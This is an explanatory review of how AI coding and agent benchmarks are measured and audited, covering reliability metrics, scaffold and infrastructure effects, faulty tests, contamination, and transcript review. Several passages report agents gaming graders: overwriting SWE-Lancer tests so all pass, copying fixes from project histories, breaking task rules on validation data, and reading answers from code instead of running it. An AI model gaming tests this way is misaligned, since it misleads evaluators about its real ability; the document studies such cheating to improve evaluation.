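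Engineers who certify aircraft or nuclear plants want to know more than how often a system works. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turn four of these engineers' concerns into twelve measurements. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from the airline part of τ-bench.

| Dimension | What it means | How they tested it |
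|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeating a task gives the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Five attempts at each task, at temperature zero where the model allows it |
| Robustness | Small disturbances do little harm | Five rewordings of each task, tool failures with a probability of 20 percent, and changed data formats |
| Predictability | The agent's confidence shows when it is right | The agent rates its confidence after finishing |
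| Safety | The agent seldom breaks rules, and does little damage when it does | A model judge looks for violations and rates their severity |

Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task counts 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one attempt differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. (Older quotations of this measure need care, because readers found a mistake in the calculation given in an earlier version of the paper.)

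Over the two years of model releases, overall reliability improved a little on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Consistency of outcomes stayed low to modest for every model. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, yet many did worse when someone reworded the request, as real customers often do. Newer models were better at stating how confident they should be, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

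Measured consistency has improved slowly partly because of the formula used to calculate it. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score for consistent outcomes, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. If an agent's chance of success on every task rose from 10 percent to 50 percent, its true consistency would fall from 0.64 to zero, and it would return to 0.64 only when the chance of success reached 90 percent. The same effect may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest instead that larger models can solve a task in more ways. The measurements of rewording, confidence and rule-breaking don't have this problem, and they seem more useful to a buyer than the combined score. However, they come from one scaffold per benchmark, so a different scaffold could change the results.

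### Simple retries against elaborate agents

Randomness can also help an agent that can check its own work, because the agent can keep trying until the check succeeds. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues showed how much of the apparent progress in agent design could come from such retries. They used a version of HumanEval in which every problem comes with a few example tests that the agent may run before it submits an answer.

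At the time, several of the best reported results on HumanEval came from elaborate designs. Reflexion had the model write down what had gone wrong before it tried again, LDB searched the failing program for the bug, and LATS explored several approaches. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with three much simpler methods. The first ran the same model again, up to five times, whenever its answer failed the example tests. The second, called warming, did the same but raised the temperature slightly each time. The third started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

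After five runs of each agent, they found no significant difference in accuracy between warming and the best of the elaborate designs. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50 percent more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The papers that introduced these designs had credited planning and reflection for their high scores, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of none that had compared its agent with simple retries. (The first method kept the temperature at zero, so it could work only because temperature zero does not give identical answers.)

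HumanEval problems are short, and the researchers left open whether planning and reflection would help on harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench. The experiment's lasting lesson is that a new agent design should have to beat a control of simple retries that cost the same.

### Nine models on nine benchmarks

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. They made 21,730 attempts, which cost about $40,000 in total, and recorded each agent's cost as well as its accuracy.

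Higher spending often brought little improvement in accuracy. The most expensive model was among the best choices for its price on only one of the nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27 percent, while GPT-5 scored 30 percent at about five times the cost. Whether three points are worth the extra money depends on the user, but a table showing only accuracy would list GPT-5 as the better model.

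Some models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. The leaderboard compared less and more reasoning in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The claim in the paper's abstract that more reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs is too strong, because the 21 include ties. Noise alone would produce a result like this if reasoning made no difference. The "high" reasoning setting for the Claude models also allowed only 4,096 tokens. The results suggest only that extra reasoning did not dependably raise scores with these models and settings.

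Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose scaffold in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research. The SWE-bench result is firmer, since a fair coin gives at least 11 heads in 12 tosses about 0.3 percent of the time and at least 9 heads about 7 percent of the time. Both results are weaker evidence than these percentages suggest, because all twelve comparisons on each benchmark used the same tasks. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

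The leaderboard's most striking cost comparison changes both the scaffold and the model. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $171 to test and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two points. The paper presents this as an effect of the scaffold, but the first agent used GPT-5 and the second used Claude Sonnet 4. On the same benchmark, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with the other, so the choice of model could determine which scaffold scores higher.

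### Changing only the scaffold

Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 scored 63.5 percent with the nano-agent scaffold and 34.9 percent with R2E-Gym, a difference of almost 29 points. Qwen3-32B scored 7.5 points higher with R2E-Gym than with nano-agent. Both differences are far larger than the run-to-run noise, so the choice of scaffold can matter a great deal. Newer experiments with popular commercial and open-source scaffolds have mostly found much smaller effects on accuracy.

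Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, the scaffolds' success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks. Each combination of model and scaffold was run only once, so Vats and Golev could not tell whether a difference of that size came from the scaffolds or from chance. The tokens used per solved task differed about fortyfold between the scaffolds Goose and OpenCode. Part of that gap probably comes from differences in how tokens were counted, which Vats and Golev list among the likely causes. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's figure works out at about 750 tokens per turn, which seems far too few for an agent that has to send the model its instructions and the conversation so far.

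In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (a harness is a scaffold), Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. To supply the missing control, they ran many of the same combinations again with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the result of 13 percent of tasks in the median comparison, and repeating the run unchanged also altered 13 percent. Changing the model altered 26 percent.

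They also used a larger set of 445 tasks, on which they could measure smaller differences. On this set, eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds ruled out a gap of more than 5 points. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends the model about twenty times as much text in instructions and tool descriptions at every step. However, Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 93 and 95 percent of the larger set with every scaffold, which leaves little room for any scaffold to improve its score.

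The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show why the control matters. In the first run, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. The difference was not significant over both runs together, but a team that had made only the second run could have published it as a finding about scaffolds.

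Two differences stood out from the noise, one against OpenCode and one in its favor. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. Much of this shortfall seems to come from replies that reach the maximum length. Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode does not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but could still be chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs on the hardest tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

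Other recent results mostly agree. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the task explained 32 percent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 percent and the scaffold 0.3 percent. The model's share was small partly because the models compared were of similar strength. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that replacing mini-SWE-agent with other scaffolds left 67 to 90 percent of verdicts unchanged and raised no model's pass@1. Each combination of model, scaffold and task was run only once, so some of the changed verdicts are surely due to chance.

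In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) found that two changes to a single scaffold had a large effect. Lewis limited the text the model could read at once to 20,480 tokens, which is very low. One version of the scaffold kept the whole conversation unchanged. The other shortened old tool results as space ran out and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second version raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the same changes also helped three other models.

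A scaffold may matter mainly when the agent runs into a limit, which would explain these results. Lewis deliberately set a tight reading limit, and Qwen3.8-27B kept reaching its maximum reply length. The 29-point gap for Devstral-2 may have a similar cause, because nano-agent allowed 500 tool calls per task and R2E-Gym only 100, though nobody has tested that explanation. A poor connection to the benchmark can also look like a scaffold effect. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection and 73.4 percent with a full one. When a capable model has enough room and a properly connected scaffold, the choice of scaffold seems to change accuracy by a few points at most.

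The choice of scaffold can still change the cost of a run. In Liu and Han's experiment, the most expensive scaffold cost under 10 percent more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash, with no detectable gain in accuracy. A scaffold with short instructions isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds because it took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and resent the growing conversation at each step. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found an even larger gap on one model: $0.08 per attempt with one scaffold and $1.86 with another, at list prices. Most of that gap arose because the provider charges less for text it has recently processed, and the discount almost never applied to the more expensive scaffold.

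### Memory, time and the test machine

Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system gave each task exactly that amount and killed any task as soon as it used more, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed the amount briefly. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how its engineers then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit, while keeping the model, scaffold and tasks fixed.

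The share of tasks that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8 percent under the strict limit to 2.1 percent at three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5 percent with no limit. The score rose by 6 points between the strict limit and no limit. It hardly moved up to three times the recommended resources, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, it rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 percentage points, so the agent must have been solving tasks that it had previously failed without crashing.

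One task, fitting a statistical model, shows how this happens. Some models start by installing a large collection of standard data-analysis software. This works when there is plenty of memory, but under the strict limit the machine runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, and they can succeed under either limit. A tight limit therefore favors agents that use little memory, while a loose one favors agents that rely on heavy tools. Both are reasonable to test, but readers can't tell from a score which one the evaluator tested.

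The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts at each. If the attempts were as noisy as those Bjarnason and colleagues measured, this gain is about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence on its own. Anthropic's engineers also had the impression that scores change with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly and agents run out of time, but they had not measured this. They advise doubting any lead of less than 3 points unless the competing agents had matching set-ups. Terminal-Bench's developers later used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, and report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

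### Stable scores that are wrong

All of these experiments measure how stable a score is, but a stable score can still be wrong. A faulty test that rejects a correct solution will reject it in every run, with every scaffold and on every machine. Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark in Anthropic's main experiment, had faults of this sort. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Repairing the defects raised agents' scores by up to 12 points, twice the largest effect of computing resources, although the ranking of the 19 agents barely changed.

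Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also distort measures of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. When they compared the two sets, the agents' confidence matched their results better on the 26 tasks than on all 50. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, and testing it five times strengthens that impression.

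The scores in the flight-delay experiment could mislead even though it had a sound grader and 312 attempts. Ten attempts broke the task's rules, for instance by training on data meant only for checking progress, and these included the seven highest scores. In the attempts that followed the rules, the agents tuned their programs on flights from 2006, the same year as the million hidden flights. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tried these programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement remained.

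## Audits of benchmark tasks and graders

Finding faulty tests requires examining the tasks and graders themselves. Since 2025, several teams have done this for the benchmarks AI companies quote most and have found serious faults in most of them.

### Ten widely used benchmarks

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues published an assessment of ten agent benchmarks, chosen largely because leading AI companies use them. They checked each one against a list of good practices and ran experiments to measure the effect of the faults they found. Seven of the ten had flawed graders, and seven had flawed tasks. Developers did not acknowledge design weaknesses in eight of the benchmarks.

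In some of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something forbidden, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader passes the agent on these tasks if the database is the same at the end as it was at the start. A proper refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does an agent that sends only empty replies. These tasks make up 38 percent of the airline tasks, so an agent that does nothing scores 38 percent, higher than the 35 percent scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

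The grader gives the same credit to an agent that correctly refuses an impossible request and to one that has given up, so the agents that give up most often gain the most. Subtracting 38 points from every airline score would be wrong, because it would also remove credit from agents that refused for the right reason. The retail part of the benchmark has the same flaw, but only 6 percent of its tasks are impossible requests.

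In another 2 percent of airline tasks, the grader looks for specific database text anywhere in the agent's reply, so an agent that pasted the entire database would pass. WebArena's text matching also ignores extra text in an answer. On WebArena tasks where the right answer is "N/A", the model judge accepts an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults inflate WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percent.

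A demonstration showed that an agent could score 100 percent on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without doing any of the jobs. The tests are in a password-protected archive on the agent's machine. The password prevents the agent from reading the files but not from listing their names and overwriting them, so the agent could replace every test with one that always passes. The demonstration doesn't show that any agent on the leaderboard did this.

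The task in KernelBench is to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The benchmark tests each kernel by running it on random numbers and comparing the output with a reference program's. It varies the numbers but never the size of the arrays or their layout in memory, so a kernel that works for only one size can pass. Zhu and colleagues rechecked kernels that another team had published and found that the share that were correct was about 31 percentage points lower than the benchmark had indicated.

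Benchmark errors can also make scores too low. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer programs, and some of its tasks use live websites. Those sites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading open-source agent's score in that section by 28 points. Since 13 is 28 percent of 46, the estimate is right only if the agent would otherwise have solved every broken task.

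Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified every available point for task validity in their assessment, partly because each task came from a real issue that a programmer had resolved. The score turned out to be too generous, because a task that the programmer who wrote its tests can solve may be nearly impossible for anyone else.

### Correct repairs that fail

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found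 that 59.4 percent of these tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

The largest group, 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, had overly strict tests, which accept only solutions written in a particular way. One of these tasks comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The agent has to make Pylint's diagram-drawing component read type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The test file imports a helper function, get_annotation, by the name the original programmer gave it, but that name doesn't appear in the issue describing the task. If an agent added the feature correctly but called its function something else, the test file would crash before testing anything.

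Another 18.8 percent of the tasks had tests for requirements missing from the issue. One task from SymPy concerns nthroot_mod, a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division counts. The agent receives only a report that the function sometimes leaves out the solution zero. The original programmer fixed this along with two other reported problems, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the first problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1 percent of tasks had miscellaneous faults.

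OpenAI found faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks it audited, or about 82 tasks, which is 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. It chose tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely to be, so the percentage doesn't generalize to the other 362 tasks, though some of those could have faults too.

These faults survived even though three developers had screened each of the 500 tasks for unfair tests in 2024. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revised version of another benchmark, suggests that screening can miss faults because some become visible only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. In its own audit, studying failed attempts uncovered 39 tasks that appeared faulty but had been missed when the instructions were compared with the tests.

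### Models that remember the answers

If a test requires a name that the issue never mentions, an agent that passes must have guessed the name, worked it out from the surrounding code or remembered it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, has tests that require an edit_only parameter, which the issue does not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

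OpenAI then tested its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination. GPT-5 questioned each model about every task in the benchmark. It had access to the issue, the human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out details. After each turn, a model judge rated how much new information about the task the answer contained. A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks.

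Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. Gemini received only a task's ID and reproduced the fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 received a hint that mentioned a missing username and wrote a fix that also checked for a missing password, as the human fix does. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the human fix deleted that comment, so it was already in Astropy's public code, and Claude could have learned it there without seeing the fix.

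The experiment is good evidence that all three companies' models were trained on parts of the benchmark. It doesn't show how many points this added to their scores, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized, and a model that can reproduce a fix when prompted may not use it when solving the task.

### The replacement and its withdrawal

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its 731 public tasks come from 11 software projects, and each task adds a written list of requirements to the problem description. OpenAI said it preferred SWE-Bench Pro because it showed less contamination. Questioning models in the same way had turned up fewer and milder cases, and no model had recited a complete fix.

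Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the new benchmark's tasks and tests. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents ran the tests and checked whether conventions in the project's code settled points that the instructions had left open. A researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers looked at each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI put the true share at about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation.

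The faults again included overly strict tests and unstated requirements. A third kind was misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. The fourth kind was tests that check too little of the requested change, which can let faulty solutions pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives an example from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The task is to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but the tests check only error handling, so a cache that never stores or finds anything passes.

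### Scoring 80 percent when 30 percent of the tasks are broken

In eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. Agents can pass some broken tasks, so a score this high is possible even if about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

Lenient tests explain part of the discrepancy. They were the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1 percent according to the agent-assisted review. Subtracting these shares from each review's total leaves 23 to 25 percent of tasks with other faults. If no agent could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be 75 to 77 percent, which is still below the reported scores.

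An overly strict test does not reject every solution, because an agent may happen to choose the name or wording that the test requires, especially if the project's other code suggests it. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) found that the 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31 percent of the tasks with overly strict tests, compared with 88 percent of the others.

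A rough calculation shows that this is enough. If 70 percent of the tasks are sound, 7 percent are too lenient and 23 percent are unfair, a model that solves 95 percent of the sound and lenient tasks and 31 percent of the unfair ones scores 66.5 + 6.7 + 7.1, or about 80 percent. The close match is partly luck, since the 31 percent comes from a different benchmark and the 95 percent is an assumption. Some models also raised their real scores by copying fixes from the projects' histories during the test.

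After SWE-Bench Pro's makers repaired or removed the faulty tasks, the best agent solved 99.4 percent of the remaining 642. We can't attribute the whole rise to the repairs, because the revised benchmark was run on newer models and had 89 fewer tasks. But there is some direct evidence that the repairs contributed. The makers describe 27 tasks whose instructions they corrected. Every agent in their earlier tests had failed the same 18 of these, and after the correction all the leading agents solved 15 of the 18.

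### Tests that accept incomplete work

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on tasks that a strong model had failed, so it was more likely to find unfair tests than lenient ones. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined the solutions that had passed. They used language models to write plausible but wrong patches for the benchmark's tasks, then wrote additional tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, or about one in five, and the leading score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

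One example concerns how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The human-written fix converts the password to text first. The original test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches that skipped the conversion also passed, though they would fail if the password were a number.

Whether those patches are wrong depends on how one reads the task. Yu and colleagues summarise the issue as a request to pass the password by a different method, and their summary doesn't mention non-text passwords. A careful programmer might well allow for them, but under the standard OpenAI applied to SymPy, the additional test could be seen as imposing an unstated requirement. Although Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests too closely tied to the human fix, their one-in-five figure still depends on how much a good repair should cover beyond the reported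 problem.

About half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had tests that could be strengthened, as did a similar share of a 150-task sample from SWE-Bench Pro. An independent audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks also found weak tests, and its most common finding was tests that barely checked the requested behaviour. The auditor published it the day after OpenAI recommended Pro, and warned people not to switch to it. OpenAI's filter was based partly on records of failed attempts, so it would tend to miss lenient tests, which produce few failures.

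### Examining every task

Aggarwal and Hu examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and all 731 in SWE-Bench Pro, which avoided the problem of picking suspicious tasks. Two language models from different companies checked each task's instructions and tests to judge whether a competent developer could write a correct solution that the tests would reject. A task counted as overly strict only if both models flagged it. On 206 tasks with known answers, the pair flagged 89 percent of the overly strict tasks and 4 percent of the sound ones. Those 206 were clear cases, though, and the models' accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

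The two models flagged 23 percent of Verified tasks and 35 percent of Pro tasks as overly strict. In Verified they flagged 117 tasks, while OpenAI had found strict tests or unstated requirements in about 75. The faults were concentrated in the tasks that agents fail. The models flagged 85 percent of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, but only 5 percent of those that at least nine in ten had solved. OpenAI's figure of 59.4 percent could therefore be accurate for its 138 tasks but far too high for the whole benchmark.

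The flagged tasks could have a low success rate because they are harder, rather than because their tests are unfair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen the suspect requirements, and checked that the unrepaired program still failed the revised tests and the human fix still passed them. They then retested 2,186 patches that had failed only the original versions of these tests, and 61 percent passed.

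Loosening any test makes it easier to pass, so Aggarwal and Hu ran a control in which the model loosened tests that neither judge had flagged. In the control, 29 percent of the failed patches passed, compared with 61 percent for the flagged tests. Most of the patches that passed in the control came from five tasks, and in four of those tasks, the patches they inspected had fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The higher rate for the flagged tests is good evidence that those tests had rejected a lot of sound work. Counting every newly passing patch as correct would raise the top submissions' scores by up to 12 points, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper bound.

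Yu and colleagues looked only for tests that were too lenient, and correcting those would lower the scores by about 15 points on average. Aggarwal and Hu looked only for tests that were too strict, and correcting those would raise the scores by about 9. Neither result gives a corrected score, because each accounts for only one kind of error. A developer and a sceptic could each cite one of them and reach opposite conclusions about whether agents are better or worse than their scores.

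### How far auditors agree

Four reviews of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks give some idea of how much the result depends on the auditor.

| Review | Who judged | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent-assisted | AI agents, then a researcher | 200 broken (27%) |
| OpenAI, engineers | Five engineers per task | 249 broken (34%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Two language models | 258 overly strict (35%) |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | AI agents and 23 engineers | 480 repaired or removed (66%) |

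The last figure includes 228 tasks, out of 480, in which the makers repaired only the grading set-up or the environment, for example by running just the relevant tests instead of a project's entire collection. In only 212 tasks, or 29 percent of the benchmark, was the main problem in the instructions or in what the tests checked. That share is very close to OpenAI's estimate, but the two counts may cover different tasks. OpenAI's engineers agreed with its agent-assisted review on the type of fault only 74 percent of the time.

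Engineers also reject many audit findings. SWE-Bench Pro's makers had 23 engineers spend 404 hours checking 200 tasks that their audits had flagged, and the engineers rejected the findings for 45 of them. More than half of those mistaken findings were that the instructions gave away the solution.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a higher standard of proof in its audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. It calls a test too strict only after the test has rejected a specific alternative fix. The audit found 1,091 of 2,265 tasks faulty, though the two model families acting as auditors disagreed about 128 of the 1,091. Running a test shows whether it rejects a patch, but somebody still has to decide whether the patch correctly answers a vaguely worded request.

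Automated audits are cheap enough to apply widely. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 50 bioinformatics tasks for under $15. The largest audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7 percent of all tasks and 14.1 percent of coding tasks. It also flagged the Pylint and SymPy tasks without access to OpenAI's article.

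These percentages are rough. Wang and colleagues compared their auditor's findings on Terminal-Bench 2 with repairs that the benchmark's maintainers had proposed. The auditor had found 14 of the 21 known faults, and 58 percent of its findings matched a known fault. Some of the other findings were real faults that the maintainers had missed. Wang and colleagues also report that average scores on SWE-bench Verified rise by 9.9 percent when they drop the flagged tasks. This is weak evidence that the flags are right, because dropping any group of hard tasks raises the average.

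### What OpenAI stood to gain

OpenAI sells coding agents that compete on the benchmarks it audited, and its agent, Codex, had done badly on SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on that benchmark and between 64 and 84 on other tests in an index by the analysis firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, the firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro in the index with DeepSWE because models could cheat by copying past fixes, and Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its own recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro the following month, in the week it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

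There is little doubt that the faults are real. Scale AI had strong reason to defend its benchmark, yet its engineers helped repair or remove two-thirds of the tasks. Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, used a different method and reached a figure similar to OpenAI's. OpenAI's interest is more of a concern for which benchmark it chose to audit and when. A company is more likely to pay for a long audit of a test on which its product does badly than of one on which it leads, and benchmarks that make every company's product look good may not be audited at all.

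### Do the faults change the rankings?

Yu and colleagues found that all 30 of the top agents changed rank under their stronger tests, and Aggarwal and Hu found that 28 of 30 would change rank if the newly passing patches counted. The leading entries on SWE-bench Verified have such close scores that even a small correction will reorder them, so these changes are less dramatic than they sound.

Buchanan and colleagues tested a wider range of agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0. No agent moved more than three places in the ranking after the repairs, but the repairs did not help all of them equally. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and the two weakest agents scored slightly lower afterwards, while Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained 7 points more than the overall trend and climbed three places. Five tasks accounted for almost two-thirds of the total change in success rates on the repaired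 tasks. Agents had solved each of these five at most 15 percent of the time before the repair and more than half the time after it.

### Audits of newer benchmarks

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated review and attempts to cheat its graders before its release, yet within months users had filed more than 50 reports of faults. Some of these faults arose after the release. In 12 of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, software packages, websites or other outside resources had changed since then, so even a task that passes a thorough audit can break later.

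Buchanan and colleagues also ran the automated audit on 34 tasks chosen at random from an early version of Harbor-Index, which collects tasks from 29 benchmarks. People checked all 34 tasks. They confirmed faults in 12 of the 14 that the audit had flagged and found at least three faults it had missed, including a wrong reference answer. More than a third of the sample was faulty, but the collection was still in development, and its makers had converted many of the tasks from other formats, which can introduce errors.

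The way a benchmark's makers write its tasks seems to matter a great deal. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, looked for tests that depend on names or file locations the agent has no way to know. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of larger software changes, 25 of 98 graded milestones had such tests. Parts of the work that depended on a hidden name failed in 80.6 percent of runs, while similar parts that didn't depend on one failed in 48.4 percent. In four other benchmarks, a third or more of the tasks had the problem when the instructions came from release notes or a language model's summary, but almost none did when people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

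After withdrawing its recommendation, OpenAI called for new benchmarks built by experienced developers. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) is one example, with 100 tasks written by working engineers. Before release, its makers checked that each grader gave full marks to the reference solution and none to unchanged code or a change with no effect. For nearly half the tasks, they also checked that the grader correctly judged alternative, lazy and deliberately deceptive solutions. These checks address both overly strict and overly lenient grading, but the benchmark's makers ran them on their own work. Pigott has released 24 of the tasks and kept the other 76 private to limit contamination, so outsiders cannot audit those 76.

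## What agents' logs show about how scores were earned

Auditing tasks can reveal a shortcut, but finding out whether an agent used it requires a log. One task in CORE-Bench, the benchmark on reproducing published research, tells the agent to run three programs in order and report the labels of the orange and blue lines in the final plot. GPT-5.4 opened the third program, found both labels in its code, and reported them correctly without running any of the three. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) gave this attempt their most serious rating, which they reserve for problems that affect whether an agent passes.

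A grader that checks only the final answer would give this attempt the same score as one that had reproduced the research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that the same ambiguity affects most agent benchmarks. For example, an agent may fix a bug by understanding the code or by copying the later fix from the project's history.

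### How researchers examine a log

The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study of 6,390 logs and says that many of the logs from the institute's tests are equivalent to dozens of pages. Few teams can read that much, so a language model usually reads the logs first and people check what it finds.

The evaluator starts with a loose question, such as whether the agent cheated, and reads some logs to turn it into a rubric, a set of conditions that different readers would apply in the same way. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the center's rubrics, which list the known ways of cheating on each benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. A model judge applies the rubric to every log and flags suspicious passages. The judge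 needs the agent's full instructions to determine what they allowed. People then check a sample of its decisions, preferably on logs not used to write the rubric.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend measuring how common a behaviour is among successes and failures separately. If agents take a shortcut mainly on tasks they fail, it has hardly inflated the score, so the important figure is the share of passes that depended on the shortcut. Suppose an agent scores 60 percent and a third of its passes depended on the shortcut. Its score without the shortcut would be between 40 and 60 percent, because it might have solved some of those tasks properly.

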